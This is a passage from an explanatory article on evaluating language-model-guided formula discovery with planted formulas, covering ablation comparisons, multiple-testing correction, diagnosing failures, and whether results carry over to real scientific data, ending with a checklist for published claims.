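| Full method and data-blind | 20 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.000008 |
| Full method and semantics-free search | 15 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Full method and name-blind | 12 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
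| Name-blind and misleading names | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. It would raise the p-value for the effect of names above the usual 0.05 threshold. The tester can still report the uncorrected value of 0.035 because this was the main comparison fixed in advance. If the tester had chosen it after seeing the results, the corrected value would be the right one to report. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on a popular exam benchmark and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after this correction, even with 14,042 questions.

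### What each pattern of results means

In the invented study, the method needed the data, and the names probably helped it exclude the five useless columns. The table lists other patterns a tester might see across a set of formulas.

| Pattern | What the tester can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Similar success with and without names, none without data | the method infers formulas from data and gains little from the names |
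| Success only with names, none without data | the method needs both, through a domain prior or partial recall |
| Success without data | the model can guess these formulas, so their recovery is no evidence of inference from data |
| Semantics-free search does as well | the data were enough, and the language model may at most have saved time |
| Success without names, failure with them | the names suggest a wrong form |
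| Success with neutral names, failure with misleading ones | the names can outweigh the data |
| Failure in every run | nothing yet about the language model, because the cause could lie elsewhere |

With a three-minute limit, the full method found 20 of the 40 formulas and the semantics-free search found 7. At a hundredth of a second per fit, the search has time to try about 18,000 of the 108,864 structures, so it should find about seven formulas. It could try every structure in about 18 minutes. The result is therefore evidence that the model saves time, but it doesn't show that the task requires a model.

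### Finding the cause of a failure

The full method failed on 20 formulas. The tester checks the scoring first because this requires no new model calls. The tester applies the earlier refitting check to each rejected answer, and a person compares the answer with the planted formula wherever the error vanishes.

Next, the tester fits the planted structure and the submitted one to the same rows. If the submitted structure predicts new noisy rows about as well, the formula may be unidentifiable from those rows. If the noise in the algae example had been 50% of the target's standard deviation instead of 10%, rejecting the closest rival would have taken about 12,000 rows. The tester can check whether identifiability was the problem by rerunning the method on noise-free data or on many more rows.

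If the planted structure clearly predicts better, the tester adds it to the method's candidates, with its constants left blank, and runs the final steps again. If the method still submits something else, the fault is in the fitting or selection. If the language model estimates constants or compares errors itself, poor handling of numbers is a likely cause. The tester can check this with a rerun in which a program does all the arithmetic. A similar change, adding a Python interpreter, allowed GPT-4.1 to find the altered gravity law.

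If the method submits the planted structure once it is on the list, the original run failed because the model never proposed it. Either the budget was too small or a misleading prior kept the model from trying it. To find out which, the tester reruns the failed formulas with 2,000 candidates and the real names, then with the original 200 and neutral names. The budget is the likely cause if only the first rerun succeeds, and the prior if only the second does. In the algae example, a biologist would expect nitrate to have no effect in the dark and would therefore multiply the light and nitrate terms. The planted formula adds them, so a model with the same expectation could use most of its 200 candidates on products. A few formulas will succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the tester should also repeat the original run unchanged.

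Real data has no planted structure to check a formula against, so Li and colleagues built PostDiag to diagnose formulas without one. It refits the formula's constants to random resamples of the data, then measures how well the predictions match the observations and how much the predictions change between refits. A formula whose predictions are stable but wrong in the same places is probably missing a term. If the predictions fit well but change a lot between refits, the formula may contain parts that the data can't determine. If they fit badly and change a lot, the formula needs rewriting.

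### From planted formulas to real data

Random formulas can penalise knowledge that is useful in practice. The expectation that algae need both light and nitrate would be right for most real tanks, but it hurts a model here. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression*, illustrate the benefit of such knowledge on real data. In their method, a language model selects which material properties PySR should use, based on descriptions of them. They estimate that this shrinks the search space by a factor of about 100,000. On ten unusual perovskites (a family of crystals), their formula for stiffness under compression had an error of 0.085, compared with 0.167 for the better of two neural networks.

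They have no way to check whether their formulas are the true laws. Their formula for another property, the band gap, includes the number of valence electrons at one site in the crystal. That number is always 1 or 11 in the data, so the data can't show how the band gap behaves for values in between. The problem is usually worse in tables of people or purchases. As *Searching for What Matters* points out, real observational data can't be used to check every claim a method might make about the effect of an intervention.

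Several studies have tested one method on both planted and real problems. Liu and colleagues ran their hypothesis generators on planted tasks and on seven real ones, such as spotting fake reviews. HypoGeniC did best on both kinds of task among the methods they ran on both, but the ranking of the language models changed. With HypoGeniC, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 came first of four models on the simplest planted tasks and last on the real ones, where Qwen came first. The scores measure different things, because the real tasks have no known answer and only show how well the hypotheses predict new cases. Adding published papers to the method's input raised accuracy on the real tasks by an average of 4.3 points for three of the models. Planted tests can't measure this benefit because a planted pattern has no literature.

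Saveliev and colleagues report a case where IGSR was useful even though it recovered the structure of the planted formula in under 6% of the LSR-Synth problems. On real genomic data, its equation suggested that DNA methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, reduces pausing by the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The researchers then treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation, and pauses became more frequent and stronger. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, though not for the equation as a whole. The experiment tested only the direction of the effect, which a guess would get right half the time, and biologists had already debated methylation's role in pausing.

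In *InsightSR*, Ling, Cun and Chen (2026) tested one method on four datasets labelled "real-world", but only the stress measurements in a metal come from an experiment. The other three, two oscillators and a bacterial growth law, use invented formulas. The method's NMSE within the training range was below 10⁻⁸ on both oscillators and 0.02 on the metal. Measurement noise could explain much of this gap. When they added noise at a level of 0.05 to the Feynman equations, the share of problems within a 10% tolerance fell from 97% to 37%.

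A high score on a real problem can also come from recall. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of DNA sequences with their proteins and asked for the genetic code, the table that assigns an amino acid to each DNA triplet. GPT-4.1 scored 82% with the real code and 13% with a randomly reassigned one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 87% to 32%. Recall probably explains most of the drop, but the real code is also easier to infer from examples because triplets that differ only in the last letter often stand for the same amino acid.

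Test scores can also understate what a model can do in a research project. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared exam-style questions with eight simulated research projects. No model did well on questions about certain metal compounds, yet three found the best of 1.37 million such compounds within 100 suggestions. GPT-5 answered 85% of questions about planning chemical syntheses correctly, but no model beat conventional programs at planning complete ones. This evidence is indirect because the questions did not use planted formulas, but GPT-6's real and simulated results in SciLaws-Bench were also only weakly related. A planted test can therefore show that a method can infer formulas from data, but a scientist choosing a method for a particular field should also test it on that field's data.

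### A checklist for published claims

- Did the researchers run the same model without data, with a similar number of attempts, and did it fail?
- How many different formulas did they test, after removing near-duplicates and without counting seeds as extra problems?
- Do the rows, noise and input ranges allow anyone to tell the planted formula from its closest rivals?
- Does "recovered" mean the right structure, including exponents, or only accurate predictions?
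- Did a strong search program without a language model get the same data and a similar budget?
- If the names helped, did the description give away any of the planted terms?
- Does the paper compare methods formula by formula, and did the researchers choose the main comparison in advance?
- Do the "real-world" data come from measurements, and what evidence other than a good fit supports the formula?
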